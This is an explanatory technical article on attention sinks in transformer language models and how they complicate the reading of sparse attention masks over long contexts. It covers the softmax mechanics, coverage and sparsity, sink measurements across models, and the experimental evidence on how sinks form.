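# Attention sinks and the reading of sparse attention maps over long contexts

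## What do an attention map and a sparse mask show?

Attention is the operation that passes information from one place in a text to another inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current large language models. An attention map records one such operation as a table of numbers between 0 and 1, which give the weight each position in the text puts on itself and on every earlier position. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks work internally, have inspected these tables since the first transformers. For long texts, the tables become too large to store, so researchers often use a sparse mask, which keeps the strongest entries of a map and drops the rest. They interpret the remaining entries as the routes information took through the model.

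Attention sinks complicate that reading. In many transformers, much of the attention goes to the first token or to a punctuation mark, whatever the text is about. The entries for these tokens are among the strongest in the map, so a mask that selects the strongest entries tends to keep them.

### Tokens, heads and the attention formula

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The feed-forward part of a layer handles every position separately. Only attention lets one position receive anything from another, so it is the natural place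 to look for how a fact early in a text affected an answer at its end.

An attention layer runs several heads in parallel. The original transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), had eight heads in each attention layer. Each head multiplies every token's vector by its own three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. When the query of position $i$ and the key of position $j$ point in similar directions, their dot product is large, and position $i$ puts more weight on position $j$. The value is the vector that position $j$ passes on when another position attends to it.

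The head first computes a score $s_{ij}$ for each pair of positions and then turns the scores into weights $A_{ij}$ with the softmax function:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. Vaswani and colleagues divide by its square root because the dot products of vectors with many entries can become so large that the softmax hardly responds to training. The sum stops at $m = i$ because a model that writes text from left to right must not use tokens it has yet to produce. In practice, the model sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. The map is therefore a triangle, with one entry in the first row and an entry for every token in the last row.

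The output of the head at position $i$ is the weighted sum of the values:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

A final learned matrix converts this sum into a vector that matches the size of the residual stream at position $i$, and the head adds the vector to that stream.

The softmax denominator makes every row of the map sum to 1. If a query's scores with three keys are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give exactly the same weights, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A weight therefore shows how a key compares with the other keys in its row, and a row in which every key is a poor match can look the same as a row with an excellent one. A head with ordinary softmax must also distribute all of its attention among the keys.

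### What a map leaves out

Vaswani and colleagues already suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret, and they printed maps in which individual heads seemed to follow the grammar of a sentence. An attention map is appealing because it lists sources with a number beside each.

The list is incomplete because each key contributes $A_{ij} v_j$ to the output, and the map contains only the first factor. Elhage and colleagues describe the basic action of a head as moving information from the residual stream of one token to that of another, and they stress that the choice of source tokens is entirely separable from the choice of what to move. The query and key matrices determine the weights, while the value and output matrices determine what information is moved. The size of a contribution is the weight multiplied by the length of the value vector, or value norm, so two keys with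 equal weights can contribute very different amounts.

In a model with more than one layer, attention to position $j$ is not necessarily attention to the word at position $j$, because heads in earlier layers may have added information from other positions to the vector there. Elhage and colleagues found a clear case in small models with two attention layers. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which lets the model continue a repeated phrase. The head's attention map accounts for the prediction for a fair number of tokens, but it doesn't show that the match depends on a first-layer head, which has already added information about the preceding token to each key. They conclude that attention maps can be read at face value where heads act in isolation, but can mislead where heads build on one another.

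### Why long contexts force the use of masks

A map over $T$ tokens has $T^2$ cells, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the storage. In *Stream*, a paper on interpretability for long texts, Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) calculate that a single map over 100,000 tokens takes 20 GB. At that length, the maps of all heads in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, take 3.84 TB.

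A single map has 10 billion cells at two bytes each, which confirms the figure of 20 GB. The total is less certain. Rosser and colleagues count 34 layers with 8 heads each, which makes 272 maps, or 5.44 TB. Both totals also include full maps for every layer. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the model has five local layers for every global one, and a local layer attends to a window of only 1,024 tokens. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists the global layers of the 4B model as 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30. These five layers, with eight full maps each, need 0.8 TB, and the 29 local layers add about 0.05 TB if one stores only their windows. Leaving out the empty upper triangle of the global maps would halve the 0.8 TB.

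The argument still holds after the correction, because several hundred gigabytes for one text in one small model is far more than a consumer graphics card can hold. The reduction also doesn't apply to a model with global attention in every layer.

Running a model over a long context is easier than inspecting its attention map. FlashAttention, a widely used method for computing exact attention, works through the map in small pieces and never holds all of it in memory. A researcher who wants the full map therefore has to compute it separately.

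### Top-k masks, blocks and coverage

A sparse mask has the shape of the map, with a 1 for every query-key link that it keeps and a 0 for every link that it drops. A top-k mask keeps the $k$ highest-scoring keys for each query. Rosser and colleagues set out the computation as it stands in Hierarchically Pruned Attention, an earlier method for faster inference on which they build. Leaving out the scaling factor, it runs:

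$$M = \mathrm{topk}(QK^\top), \qquad \tilde{A} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{mask}_M(QK^\top)\big), \qquad O = \tilde{A}V$$

The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, one per row. With a sparse mask, the softmax runs over only the kept links, which rescales their weights to sum to 1 (renormalisation). In the row with three keys, a top-2 mask drops the key with weight 0.090, and the other two weights rise from 0.665 and 0.245 to 0.731 and 0.269, keeping the same ratio.

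Coverage is the share of the full attention weight that falls on the links a mask keeps. For one query it is

$$C_i = \sum_{j \le i} M_{ij} A_{ij}$$

where $A$ is the map before any renormalisation. The top-2 mask in the example has a coverage of 0.91. The distinction between the map before and after masking matters, because the renormalised weights add up to 1 however much the mask has dropped, and nobody can recover the coverage from them.

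A fixed $k$ keeps the same number of keys for every query, whether its attention rests on a few keys or spreads over thousands. A coverage-threshold mask, or top-p mask, instead adds keys in order of weight until coverage reaches a target, so a head keeps more keys when its attention is more widely spread. The row above needs two keys to reach a target of 0.90 and all three to reach 0.95. In *The Sparse Frontier*, a large comparison of sparse attention methods, Nawrot, Li and colleagues (2025) name FlexPrefill, Twilight, Tactic and SampleAttention among the methods that set such a threshold, for instance at 95% of the attention weight.

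Papers on sparse attention also report sparsity, which is easy to confuse with coverage. Nawrot and colleagues define sparsity as the fraction of query-key interactions that a method does not compute, so a method with a sparsity of 0.9 computes 10% of them. Every link counts equally towards sparsity, whereas coverage is the total weight on the links that a mask keeps. A mask can therefore drop nearly every link in a row and still have a coverage close to 1 if the few remaining links have nearly all the weight.

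Many methods select larger units than single keys, because graphics processors handle contiguous stretches of memory more efficiently. Nawrot and colleagues describe units including square tiles (for example, 64 by 64 tokens), vertical columns (one key that all queries keep) and, during text generation, pages of consecutive stored keys. Rosser and colleagues match their blocks roughly to units of language, with 32 tokens for a sentence and 128 for a paragraph. A top-k mask over blocks keeps $k$ blocks of keys for each block of queries. Much of the appeal of blocks is that they make the table smaller. At 100,000 tokens, blocks of 32 reduce it from 10 billion cells to just under 10 million. The mask is also less detailed, because each kept cell stands for 1,024 pairs of tokens and does not show which of them had the high score. Some methods rank a block by its strongest pair and others by a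 pooled summary of its tokens, so the same kept cell can mean different things in two papers.

To find the true top $k$ keys for every query, a program has to compute every score, which is the quadratic computation the mask is supposed to avoid. Methods for long contexts therefore estimate which keys or blocks will score highest, so their masks can miss links that belong in the true top $k$.

Most sparse attention methods are designed to make models run more efficiently, and for that it is enough that the model still gives good answers with fewer links, but interpretation requires more. Rosser and colleagues, who use their mask for interpretation, present the kept links as layer-by-layer routes from a fact in the text to the output, although they also state that the method "makes no causal claims". The mask directly shows only that, for a given head and query, the kept keys scored higher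 than the dropped ones, or that a program estimated they did.

### The sink and the question it raises

An attention sink is a token that receives a disproportionate share of attention from many queries, whatever its content. The term does not imply any particular purpose for that attention.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* to describe the first few tokens of a text. In the language models they examined, these tokens drew heavy attention even when irrelevant to the task. Some later definitions go further. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines sinks as uninformative tokens and treats the mismatch between high attention and low content as their essential property. This may well describe most sinks accurately, but it is an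 awkward definition for interpreting a map because it assumes that the heads attending to a sink take little or nothing from it, which needs to be tested.

For a sparse mask, the question is whether a kept link means that the head read something from the token at the other end. We can work through this using an invented row of attention weights, with round values to keep the arithmetic simple.

The query is the last token in a text of 8,192 tokens, so it can attend to 8,192 keys. One key is a sink, and four belong to a fact that the model needs for its answer. Researchers call this fact the needle, after tests that hide one relevant statement in a long, irrelevant text. The other 8,187 keys are background and have equal weights. The weights on all 8,192 keys add up to 1.

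| Keys | Number of keys | Weight of each key | Combined weight | Value norm of each key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| Needle | 4 | 0.015 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Background | 8,187 | about 0.000005 | 0.04 | 1 |

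## How much attention do sinks take, and which tokens are they?

The sink in the invented row takes 90% of the query's attention, which is high but realistic. In recent models, a single token often takes 40% to 65% of the attention on average, and some heads put more than 95% of their attention on it. This token is usually the first in the text, but in some models it can also be a full stop, a newline or a word such as "of".

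### Early sightings in BERT and GPT-2

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) described the pattern in *What Does BERT Look At?*, four years before Xiao and colleagues named it. BERT is an early language model from Google whose tokens can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. Clark and colleagues ran it on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, most of them 128 tokens long, and averaged the attention of each of its 144 heads. Every passage contained two separator tokens, which mark the end of a paragraph. An even spread would give the two together about 1/64 of the attention, but in layers 6 to 10 they received more than half. Heads in early layers favoured a special token at the start of the passage, while heads in the deepest layers favoured full stops and commas.

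Attention heads in GPT-2, which generates text from left to right, favour the first token. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019) describes many heads that put all their attention there and calls this a null pattern. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019), Vig and Belinkov measured this attention across 10,000 sentences in GPT-2 small. The first token received 57% of the attention on average and over 97% in some heads, though heads in the initial layers gave it little. They considered this attention uninformative and excluded it from the rest of their analysis.

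Even a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token a sizeable share, because the early rows of a left-to-right map cover only a few tokens. The sentences had about 28 tokens on average, and at that length an even spread gives the first token 14%. GPT-2 gave it 57%, about four times as much.

### The sliding-window experiment

Xiao and colleagues encountered sinks while trying to limit the size of the cache in which a text-generating model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens. This cache grows with every new token. One way to limit it is to keep only the most recent tokens in a sliding window, but the model's predictions collapse once the text outgrows the window and the first tokens drop out.

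Xiao and colleagues measured the collapse with perplexity, the exponential of the model's average prediction loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 5 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. They ran Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, on a book of 65,000 tokens, with a cache that held 1,024 tokens.

| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1,024 most recent | 5,158.07 |
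| First 4 and 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
| 4 newlines in place of the first 4, and 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

Giving four of the 1,024 places to the first tokens restores the model's performance. In the last row, a control, Xiao and colleagues replaced those four tokens with newlines to remove their meaning. The model still attended strongly to the newlines, and the perplexity was only 0.20 higher. They conclude that the position of the first tokens matters more than their content.

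They attribute the collapse to renormalisation, which raises all the other weights when the sink is removed. In the invented row, removing a sink with 90% of the attention would multiply every other weight by ten.

A second test, on 400,000 tokens from a collection of books, varied the number of initial tokens in the cache. The cache held 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the other models.

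| Initial tokens kept | Falcon-7B | MPT-7B | Pythia-12B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.90 | 460.29 | 21.62 | 3,359.95 |
| 1 | 12.12 | 14.99 | 11.95 | 11.88 |
| 2 | 12.12 | 15.00 | 12.09 | 10.51 |
| 4 | 12.12 | 14.99 | 12.09 | 9.59 |
| 8 | 12.12 | 14.98 | 12.02 | 9.54 |

Xiao and colleagues recommend keeping four tokens because one or two do not fully restore performance. Their results support this only for Llama-2-7B, since one token is enough for the other three models. The models also differ in how much they depend on the first token. Removing it raises perplexity by about half in Falcon-7B and several hundredfold in Llama-2-7B.

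Keeping the first tokens in the cache does not let a model use text that has left the window. In a question-answering test with four initial and 2,044 recent tokens in the cache, a long-context version of Llama-2-7B answered 75.3% of questions correctly when the answer lay 1,840 tokens back and none when it lay 2,300 tokens back.

### Massive activations and the tokens that carry them

Tokens that act as sinks often have an unusual hidden state, the vector in the residual stream at their position. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few entries in these vectors are thousands of times larger than the rest. They call an entry a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median.

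The largest activation had a magnitude of 2,622 in LLaMA2-7B, where the median was 0.2, and 7,100 in Mixtral-8x7B, where the median was 0.3. A short sentence produces about 40,000 activations at each layer of LLaMA2-7B, and at most four of them were massive. Massive activations occur in the same few dimensions regardless of the text. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear abruptly in the output of layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30. From layer 3 onwards, most of the attention goes to the tokens that carry them, which suggests that massive activations help produce the sink.

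Sun and colleagues sorted models by the tokens at which they found massive activations.

| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | LLaMA2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token and first full stop or newline | LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-7B-Chat |
| First token, delimiters and some words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of" | LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

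This classification helps in judging the newline control, because a newline is not a neutral token in every model. In LLaMA2-7B, the first newline can have massive activations, so a newline control would not clearly separate position from content. Xiao and colleagues ran their control on the 13B model, where only the first token has massive activations, whatever that token is. The control therefore supports their conclusion about position, at least for that model.

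The location can also depend on whether the text includes a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which many models expect before the first word. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) points out that Sun and colleagues left it out by default, and tests each model with and without it. According to *House of Cards* (2024), the massive activations in Mistral-7B lie at the first full stop, not the first token, when there is no BOS. With a BOS at the start, they move to the BOS. If the BOS comes after the full stop, both tokens have them. In Llama-2, they depend on the starting position but not on the BOS itself.

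*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports a slightly different pattern in Mistral-7B. At layer 2, the hidden states of the BOS token and the first newline have norms hundreds of times the median, while those of later newlines are ordinary. The two accounts may differ because one concerns a full stop and the other a newline. Either way, a researcher who treats every newline or full stop in a long document as a sink will discard many ordinary tokens.

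### Sink mass by model, layer and length

Recent studies often report how many heads have a sink. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, first average the weight that a head puts on position $k$ over all queries that can attend to it. They then count the heads in which this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\alpha_k^{l,h} = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} A_{ik}^{l,h}, \qquad \mathrm{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\big(\alpha_k^{l,h} > \epsilon\big)$$

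Here $T$ is the length of the text, $L$ the number of layers and $H$ the number of heads per layer. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Gu and colleagues found sinks at the first token in small models as well as large ones, and even in texts made of random tokens. Chat models had about as many sinks as their base models. But in Mistral and LLaMA models, the sink disappeared when the text repeated a single token.

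Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the measure to newer models in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, using a threshold of 0.3 and texts of up to 64 tokens. The table shows the percentage of heads with a sink at the first position.

| Model | With BOS | Without BOS | Without BOS, first two layers excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.69 | 89.40 | 95.35 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90.32 | 79.49 | 90.85 |
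| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.14 | 89.78 | 96.69 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 87.45 | 1.87 | 1.92 |

Without a BOS, the Llama models lose some sinks in the first two layers and almost none in higher layers. In Mistral, the sink at the first position nearly vanishes. Peng and colleagues conclude that the BOS is the only cause of the sink in Mistral, but their measure covers only the first position. That measure would also fall to almost zero if the sink had moved to the first full stop, as the massive activations do in *House of Cards*.

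Peng and colleagues note that some model families, such as Qwen and Pythia, never use a BOS but still form a sink at the first position. Figures for the Qwen3 family come from models that process images as well as text. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave such models an image and a question, and identified the text token that received the most attention from the question. In Qwen3-VL-4B, this token received 54% of the question's attention, averaged over heads and the layers they examined. Across the seven models with full attention in every layer, the figure ranged from 40% in Pixtral-12B to 65% in InternVL3.5-2B.

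Sink attention varies greatly between layers, which an average over layers hides. In Llama-2-7B, as in GPT-2, the lowest layers have little of it. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) reports how attention is divided in each layer of a model that controls robots from images and instructions. In 12 of the model's 18 layers, the BOS receives more attention than all the image tokens combined and more than all the instruction tokens combined. The gap is widest in the second layer, where the BOS receives 78%, the instruction 11% and the image 1%.

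Su and colleagues cite a finding that the first token receives the highest attention weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. The highest weight in a row can still be small, so this percentage does not show how much attention the sink takes.

For long contexts, it matters whether the sink's share shrinks as more tokens compete for attention. Xiao and colleagues measured the attention from the last token of a 4,096-token text to the first token in Llama-2-7B, averaged over 256 texts. In every layer except the bottom two, it often exceeded half, which is more than 2,000 times the 0.02% each token would get if attention were spread evenly. GPT-2 gave its first token a similar percentage in sentences of 28 tokens. The two models are too different to establish a trend, but the sink's share differed far less between the two lengths than an even share would.

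How far a sink exceeds an even share of attention depends on how that even share is calculated. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) defines sink mass as the share of attention on the first position, and excludes the first query because it can attend only to itself. It reports a sink mass near 0.5 for an untreated model at 160 tokens and calls this about 80 times an even split. That multiple uses a baseline of 1/160, which is correct only for the last query. Earlier queries can attend to fewer tokens, so their even shares are larger, and the average over all queries after the first is about 0.03. Against that average, the sink receives about 17 times an even share, which is still a large excess.

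### Rules for detecting a sink

The simplest rule treats the first position as the sink. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, averages the attention to that position and calls the result a BOS sink score. In a model without a BOS token, the score measures attention to whichever token begins the text. The rule works well for Llama models but fails when the sink is elsewhere.

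In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) studied Stable Diffusion 3, which generates an image by removing noise in many steps. Its attention runs in both directions over a joint sequence of image and text tokens, so the first position has no special advantage. For each head and step, they averaged the attention that every token received and called the token with the highest average the top sink. In a middle layer, this token received 9.5% of the attention, at least 400 times what it would receive if attention were spread evenly.

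The top sink was almost never at index 0, the first position. Wu and Summa report an overlap of less than 0.1% in their text, but their table gives less than 0.2% for two of the three layers. The sinks were at indices of about 4,016 to 4,231, mostly among the early text tokens. Removing index 0 from these maps would have left nearly all the sink attention in place. Wu and Summa's method avoids this problem, but it always returns a top token, even for a head that spreads its attention evenly.

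The measure of Gu and colleagues works for any position, but they state that there is no principled way to find the best threshold, and that comparisons require a fixed text length, such as 64 tokens. Length matters because, when a head spreads its attention evenly, the average weight on the first token falls from 0.34 in a text of 8 tokens to 0.07 at 64 tokens and 0.002 at 4,096. At a threshold of 0.3, such a head counts as having a sink at 8 tokens, while at 4,096 the first token needs about 140 times its even share. The exact threshold may matter less when the length is fixed. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) finds the same overall trends in its experiments with thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5.

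A third rule adds up all the attention a token receives and compares the total with the mean over all tokens. Su and colleagues write it as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{T} A_{ij} > \tau \cdot \mu_A$$

where $\mu_A$ is the mean total and $\tau$ is a large number, such as 1,000. Each of the $T$ rows sums to 1, so the mean total is always exactly 1, and a token passes if its column adds up to more than 1,000. No token can pass in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer, however strong the sink. At 4,096 tokens, the first token needs an average weight of 24%, and at 100,000 tokens it needs only 1%. Tokens near the end can't pass at any length, because too few queries come after them. The rule may suit sinks near the start of a long document, but it misses a delimiter that attracts attention only in the last few hundred tokens.

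All these rules use only attention, so they can confuse a sink with a token that a head is reading. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* sets aside the BOS, the first 64 positions, newlines and any token with more than 5% of the attention in the window. The last criterion would keep the four needle tokens in the invented row, which have 1.5% each. If a single token contained the whole fact and had 6%, the same criterion would discard it as a sink.

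Some researchers therefore add a property of the token itself. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that punctuation can form local sinks and suggests looking for high attention together with a low value norm. Zhang and colleagues tested value norm and five other features as detectors of sinks among image tokens. They used images where the location of the relevant object was known, and defined a sink as a token outside that location that received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention within the image were spread evenly. They scored each feature by the percentage of the time it ranked a sink above another image token, so 100 is perfect and 50 is chance.

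Low value norm scored 72 on average over the seven models with such sinks, but only 8 in the worst of them, where most sinks had larger value norms than other tokens. The size of the hidden state, which reflects massive activations, averaged 80 and fell to 25. The direction of a token's key was the best feature, scoring at least 99 in every model. After subtracting the mean image key, Zhang and colleagues measured how closely each key pointed in the direction of the text sink's key. The method requires a known text sink, and they tested it only on image tokens.

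## How does a transformer come to form a sink?

The best detector that Zhang and colleagues found was the direction of a token's key. In Llama models and others of similar design, the key of a sink gets its direction in four steps:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers treat it differently from every other token.
2. The feed-forward part of an early layer turns this difference into a massive activation.
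3. Normalisation before each later attention layer shrinks everything else in the vector, so the token's key is nearly the same in every text.
4. In many heads, the queries of other tokens point towards this key.

Of the four steps, the first has the strongest support from experiments that alter a model. Much of the evidence for the other three comes from inspecting trained models, which shows correlation but not causation. GPT-2 and Mistral depart from this sequence.

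### The first token has no context

The first token's attention to itself is always 1, so a head's output at the first position is the token's own value, while its output at a later position is usually an average of several values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, point out that this reduces the whole attention layer to a fixed linear map for the first token:

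$$\mathrm{Attn}(\tilde{x}_1) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^{h} W_V^{h}\, \tilde{x}_1$$

Here $\tilde{x}_1$ is the token's normalised vector, and $W_V^h$ and $W_O^h$ are the value and output matrices of head $h$. The rest of the text does not affect the result.

Averaging also makes vectors shorter, because the parts that differ partly cancel out. Peng and colleagues model this with values of length 1 that all have a cosine of $\alpha$ with a common direction and otherwise point in random directions. If a token distributes its attention with weights $p_j$, the expected squared length of the output is

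$$\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_j p_j^2$$

For the first token, the sum and the length are both 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and attention spread evenly over ten tokens, the length falls to 0.57.

The measured difference is smaller. In Llama-3.1-8B without a BOS token, the output of the first attention layer has an average length of 0.87 at the first position, 0.82 at the second and 0.59 at the 65th. The 6% gap between the first two positions is a weak signal. Peng and colleagues also stress that mixing values from different contexts blurs any direction the outputs share, whereas the first token's output preserves it. Their plots show the first-position vectors forming a separate cluster before the feed-forward part of the second layer, but this observation does not test the explanation.

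Almost any token can take this role. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each token in the vocabulary first in the input to seven Llama and Qwen models, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of them developed massive activations. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed during training.

### A feed-forward layer amplifies the difference

The feed-forward part of a Llama layer computes two linear functions of its input, passes one through a smooth gate and multiplies the results. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the gate has almost no effect on tokens that develop massive activations, so the output depends on the square of the input. For an entry $k$ that becomes massive, a single direction $s$ accounts for nearly all of this:

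$$F_k(\tilde{x}) \approx \lambda_k (s \cdot \tilde{x})^2 = \lambda_k\, d_{\text{model}} \cos^2\theta$$

The constant $\lambda_k$ comes from the layer's weights, $d_{\text{model}}$ is the number of entries in the vector, and $\theta$ is the angle between $s$ and $\tilde{x}$. Squaring the cosine makes the layer highly selective, so a token with a cosine of 0.9 gets an output 2,025 times as large as one with a cosine of 0.02.

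All the massive entries respond to nearly the same direction, which explains why they appear together and in nearly fixed proportions. The amplification causes the abrupt jump, which happens at layer 2 in Llama-2-7B and layer 7 in Qwen3-8B. Later layers typically add values hundreds or thousands of times smaller to these entries, so the massive values persist in the residual stream until a layer near the end cancels them.

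Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain sinks at full stops and newlines in a similar way. In many early-layer heads, these tokens attend mainly to themselves, which approximates the isolation of the first token. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, which also traces sinks to isolation, treats it as an open question whether this accounts for sinks that arise naturally in the middle of a text.

### Normalisation fixes the key, and queries align with it

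Most current models rescale a token's vector to a standard length before each attention layer. Suppose a vector of 4,096 entries contains two massive values, 2,000 and 1,000, and every other entry is 0.2. Normalisation turns the massive values into about 57 and 29 and the others into 0.006. Without the massive values, the entries of 0.2 would become 1. The word's own information is still there, but it is about 175 times weaker than in an ordinary token.

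Two tokens with massive activations in the same proportions therefore give the next attention layer almost identical inputs. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured cosine similarities close to 1 between such tokens in Llama-2-7B after the amplifying layer, though the tokens differed before that layer. In each head, the keys of these tokens typically span only one or two dimensions.

A nearly constant key becomes a sink only if queries match it. The dot product separates into lengths and an angle:

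$$q_i \cdot k_1 = \lVert q_i \rVert\, \lVert k_1 \rVert \cos\theta_{i1}$$

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports that in Llama-3-8B, the first token has a much shorter key vector than other tokens, which should lower its attention score. It still scores far higher than the others because its key vector points in nearly the same direction as the queries.

For example, in a head with 128-entry vectors, a query of length 16 and a sink key of length 10 with a cosine of 0.8 between them have a dot product of 128. Dividing by $\sqrt{128}$ gives a score of 11.3. A key twice as long but at right angles to the query scores 0. The sink gets 99.9% of the attention against 63 such keys, and 91% against 8,191. This is one way a sink can keep its share as the text grows.

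Heads without a sink receive the same massive activation, but their queries are no closer to the sink's key than to ordinary keys. The evidence for this contrast is two-dimensional plots of queries and keys. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also tested the geometry by training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. They reasoned that larger heads have more room to keep sink keys apart from ordinary ones. The share of heads with a sink rose from 4% with 8 entries per head to 46% with 128. When they reduced the number of heads as head size grew, to keep total capacity constant, the share still rose from 11% to 46%.

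### Cutting other tokens off from their context

If isolation makes the first token a sink, isolating another token should make that token a sink too. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* reports this test on five trained models, using 64-token texts without a BOS. In every head, the token at position 16 could attend only to itself, while later tokens could attend to it as usual. The table gives the percentage of heads with a sink, at a threshold of 0.3.

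| Model | Position 16, normal | Position 16, isolated | First position, with 16 isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.7 | 84.0 | 91.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1 | 74.2 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.0 | 50.9 | 72.8 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 2.0 |

Isolating the token in three early layers was enough to reproduce at least 90% of these values, but isolating it in middle or late layers had almost no effect. The isolated token also developed massive activations, so the experiment provides causal evidence for the start of the sequence, at least in the Llama and Qwen models.

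The new sink does not replace the old one. At a threshold of 0.5, at most 3% of heads still count as having a sink at position 16, probably because attention is split between two tokens with nearly the same key.

Peng and colleagues cite a similar result by Li and colleagues, who turned a token in the middle of a text into a sink by blocking it from attending to earlier tokens. Increasing the variance of the token's attention output also produced a sink, but lengthening its vector did not.

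Isolation could matter because the token attends to itself or because its output contains only one value. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* separates these explanations using texts that repeat one token. All the values are then identical, so every output equals that value however the attention is distributed. In Llama-3.2-3B, every position developed massive activations, and the attention spread across them. Gu and colleagues found no sink in such texts because every token has the key of a sink.

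Inserting one different token among the first three positions brought back a sink at the first position in 69% to 80% of heads in Llama-3.2-3B, 7% to 16% in Mistral, and less than 1% in Pythia. Unmixed values therefore explain sinks well in the Llama models and Qwen2, but they explain little in Pythia, even though forced isolation works there in ordinary text.

Mistral relies more on the BOS token. When the researchers swapped the BOS with the token at position 16, 64% of Mistral's heads had a sink at position 16 and 17% had one at the first position. In Llama-2-7B, the figures were 76% and 92%, so its sinks depend on both the BOS and the first position. Peng and colleagues attribute Mistral's behaviour to sliding-window attention, which stops tokens far from the first token from attending to it directly during training. The sliding window can't be the whole explanation, because Gu and colleagues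 still found a sink at the first token in models trained with a large enough window.

### Does position encoding create the sink?

Most recent open models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. RoPE cannot give the first token its distinctive vector, because it changes only the attention scores, and the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 whatever the score. RoPE could still raise the scores between later queries and the first key.

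*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* tests whether rotary position encoding (RoPE) creates sinks by rotating the first token's key as if the token stood at a random later position. The share of heads with a sink at the first position fell only slightly in Llama-2-7B (from 93.1% to 92.7%) and Qwen2-7B (from 81.7% to 79.3%), and it rose in Mistral (from 3.4% to 15.3%). The intervention left the queries unchanged, so it doesn't rule out every contribution from RoPE. Gu and colleagues also found sinks in models trained with each of six treatments of position, including RoPE (18% of heads) and no explicit encoding (20%).

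GPT-2 is different, according to *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026). It adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, and its queries include a learned bias vector that is the same for every token. The researchers altered the smallest GPT-2 model in several ways and measured the average attention from the second half of each 40-token text to its first position, in layers 4 to 11.

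| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to first position (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3 |
| Erase the first token's word embedding | 56.1 |
| Give the first token the position vector of the second | 1.7 |
| Swap the first two position signals after the first feed-forward layer | 3.5 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 25.1 |
| Skip all feed-forward layers | 28.3 |
| Zero the three key-matrix columns for the massive entries | 36.7 |
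| Zero three random key-matrix columns | 56.3 |

The third row matters most for the dispute because the first token still attends only to itself, yet the sink nearly vanishes when that token's position vector changes. Isolation is therefore not enough to form a sink in GPT-2, where the first position's vector supplies the signature. The later steps resemble those in Llama. A feed-forward layer amplifies the signature into massive entries, and the resulting key aligns with the queries, which in GPT-2 happens through the query bias.

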